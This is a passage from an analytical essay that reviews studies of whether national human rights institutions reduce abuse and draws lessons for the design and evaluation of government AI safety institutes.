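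The study's most striking example is Indonesia, where President Suharto founded a commission in 1993, shortly before an international conference on human rights, and put generals on it. Its members nevertheless began to identify prisoners held without a clear charge or trial, and five years later abuse had declined overall. This suggests that a body founded for show can come to do real work. However, Suharto fell from power in May 1998, also five years after the founding, and the end of his dictatorship could easily have reduced abuse without the commission.

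### Which safeguards went with effective institutions

Cole and Ramirez asked what happened to abuse across the whole country and found that every type of institution helped, which might suggest that formal powers don't matter much. Linos and Pegram (2017) reached a different conclusion in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* by comparing the institutions with one another to see which were effective.

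They combined case studies with a statistical analysis. The analysis used their own data on how governments had designed the institutions, together with data on democracy, human rights, income, trade and armed conflict. This let them compare institutions with different safeguards in otherwise similar countries. They found that formal safeguards contribute "greatly" to effectiveness, even in authoritarian countries and in countries moving towards democracy. The pattern also held when they used a different cutoff for classifying countries as democracies.

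The power to handle complaints was particularly useful. Linos and Pegram attribute this to the public support it brings. People in many towns will object if the president tries to close an institution that helped them get a pension or get a relative out of jail. An institution that only advises ministers has few supporters outside the capital. Complaints should also help the staff with their other work, because a hundred similar complaints about one police station are hard to dismiss as coincidence.

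One of their cases is Peru, whose ombudsman's office began work in 1996 under the increasingly authoritarian President Alberto Fujimori. The constitution required a two-thirds vote of Congress to appoint or dismiss the ombudsman, and public bodies had to cooperate with the office. Peru is a good test of whether formal safeguards matter, because a friendly government might have listened to the office without them.

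The Danish Institute for Human Rights published an early version of the research in 2015 as a working paper, *Interrogating Form and Function*. The institute is itself a national human rights institution, so it had an interest in the findings. This is less of a concern because five anonymous experts reviewed the final article for a law journal.

Both studies can be right. Founding any institution may help somewhat, for example by giving victims and foreign critics somewhere to send evidence, while stronger safeguards make some institutions more effective than others. But an institution can be effective without reducing torture. It might handle thousands of complaints well while the army, which it has no authority over, goes on torturing people.

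### Willing governments may explain part of the result

A government that wants to reduce torture is more likely to found an institution and to give it powers. It is also more likely to retrain the police and prosecute guards. If torture then falls, the institution may get the credit for what the government would have done anyway.

Suppose 50 governments want to reduce abuse and 50 do not. The willing ones cut abuse by 20% with or without a human rights institution, and the others don't cut it at all. Now suppose that 40 of the willing governments and 10 of the unwilling ones set up an institution. Abuse falls by an average of 16% in the countries with an institution (40 × 20% ÷ 50) and 4% in the countries without one (10 × 20% ÷ 50). A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the institutions cut abuse by 12 percentage points.

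If a researcher could see which governments were willing, she would compare them only with each other, and the difference would disappear. Since she can't, she has to use things she can measure, such as how democratic the country is.

Cole and Ramirez tried to solve this with regression models that account for the fact that countries don't found institutions at random. Such models usually estimate what made a country likely to found an institution, then use that estimate to separate the institution's effect from the reasons for founding it. They work well only if the researchers have captured the important reasons. When a change of ruler brings both a commission and a gentler police force, the commission's effect is hard to separate from that of the new ruler. Argentina, the study's other detailed example, presents the same difficulty as Indonesia, because reforms and setbacks there followed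 changes of government and an economic crisis.

The lack of improvement in civil and political rights is another clue that government willingness doesn't explain everything, since willing governments would probably improve free speech as well as reduce torture. But Ramirez himself thinks many countries lack commitment to civil and political rights, while nearly all agree that torture is serious. If so, willingness could still explain the results, because governments may be willing to reduce torture but not to improve free speech.

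Linos and Pegram answer part of the problem well by showing that safeguards also helped in authoritarian countries, where governments are less likely to want a strong watchdog. Their earlier research on the Paris Principles found that even authoritarian states adopted the firmly worded safeguards, so having one is relatively weak evidence of a government's intentions.

The same reasoning weakens the finding about complaints. The Principles make the power to handle complaints optional, and authoritarian states tended to neglect optional provisions. An authoritarian government that granted the power anyway may have been unusually tolerant, which may partly explain why its institution did well. Linos and Pegram's account of how complaints build support is convincing, but a simple comparison of institutions with and without the power probably overstates its effect.

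Formal safeguards probably do some good, but how much is far less certain. Researchers could test this better by following governments that added a safeguard mainly to protect their institution's grade, since those governments had a reason to act other than a wish to reduce abuse. Our World in Data's *Countries with accredited independent national human rights institutions* (2025) records each country's grade from 2000 to 2024, which would help researchers find such cases.

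### What researchers could test on AI institutes

Nobody can repeat these studies on AI institutes yet because there are too few observations. More than 120 countries over 24 years give up to about 2,900 yearly observations, while ten members of the Network over three years give 30. Researchers would do better to study single tests or incidents. For example, they could treat each flaw that the British institute reports as a separate observation and check whether the developer repairs it.

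The table lists comparisons that are already possible or may soon be.

| Feature | Possible comparison | What would suggest that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Legal independence | The American centre before and after Congress puts it into law, if it does | The centre publishes results that the White House dislikes and keeps its director |
| Power to demand information | The EU's AI Office and the British institute after the same incident | The AI Office learns facts that the developer did not volunteer to the British |
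| Handling complaints | Cases at the AI Office that began with a complaint and cases that did not | Complaints uncover problems that its staff had missed |
| Outside grading | An institute before and after its first review | The government corrects a fault that the reviewers named |

A statute would indicate that an institute is independent only if it limited the government's power to dismiss the director or stop publications. A statute also might not protect the institute's budget. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission was created by statute, yet The Guardian reported in 2012 that cuts had halved its workforce.

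Grading would be the easiest of the four to introduce, because the institutes could review one another without a treaty. The A grade matters to governments partly because it brings speaking rights at the UN. An AI grade would need a reward too, such as access to sensitive findings members would share if the Network adopted membership tiers. Reviewers would have to look at practice as well as law, because the British institute would get a poor grade on formal powers alone, although it has found flaws that OpenAI then fixed. The human rights committee has sometimes made this kind of allowance, as in 2015, when it called the Palestinian commission effective even though the commission lacked a proper statute.

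The five-year delay is a reason not to judge AI institutes too early, since the oldest of them will not be five until November 2028. A capable institute may also make its country look worse at first, just as a developer can look worse after searching its logs thoroughly.

### Watching a state and testing a company

A human rights institution investigates the government that funds it, so it mainly needs protection from that government. An AI institute mostly tests private companies, so it needs independence from them. The American centre's troubles show that an AI institute may also need protection from its own government, especially if that government wants its national companies to beat foreign competitors.

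The power to demand information also works differently for AI institutes. When an ombudsman asks for a prison's records, the prison belongs to the same state, so a court or parliament there can insist that it hand them over. An AI institute has no such backing when it asks for a foreign company's logs, so a strong domestic law would help the American centre far more than the Australian institute.

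Complaints will probably be less valuable for AI as well. Someone beaten by the police knows what happened and usually who did it, but the victim of an AI agent may notice nothing, as in the Medicare break-in. Complaints could still reveal harms that users do notice, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. They might also give an AI institute the kind of public support that protected human rights institutions from hostile governments.

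Ramirez's explanation for the difference between torture and free speech may carry over better. He argues that international principles have an effect where nearly every country accepts them. If so, AI institutes should have the most effect on dangers that almost all governments fear, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, and the least on disputed questions, such as what a chatbot may say about politics. This prediction would be hard to test. Researchers have rated torture and political killings country by country for decades, but no comparable yearly record exists for harm from AI.
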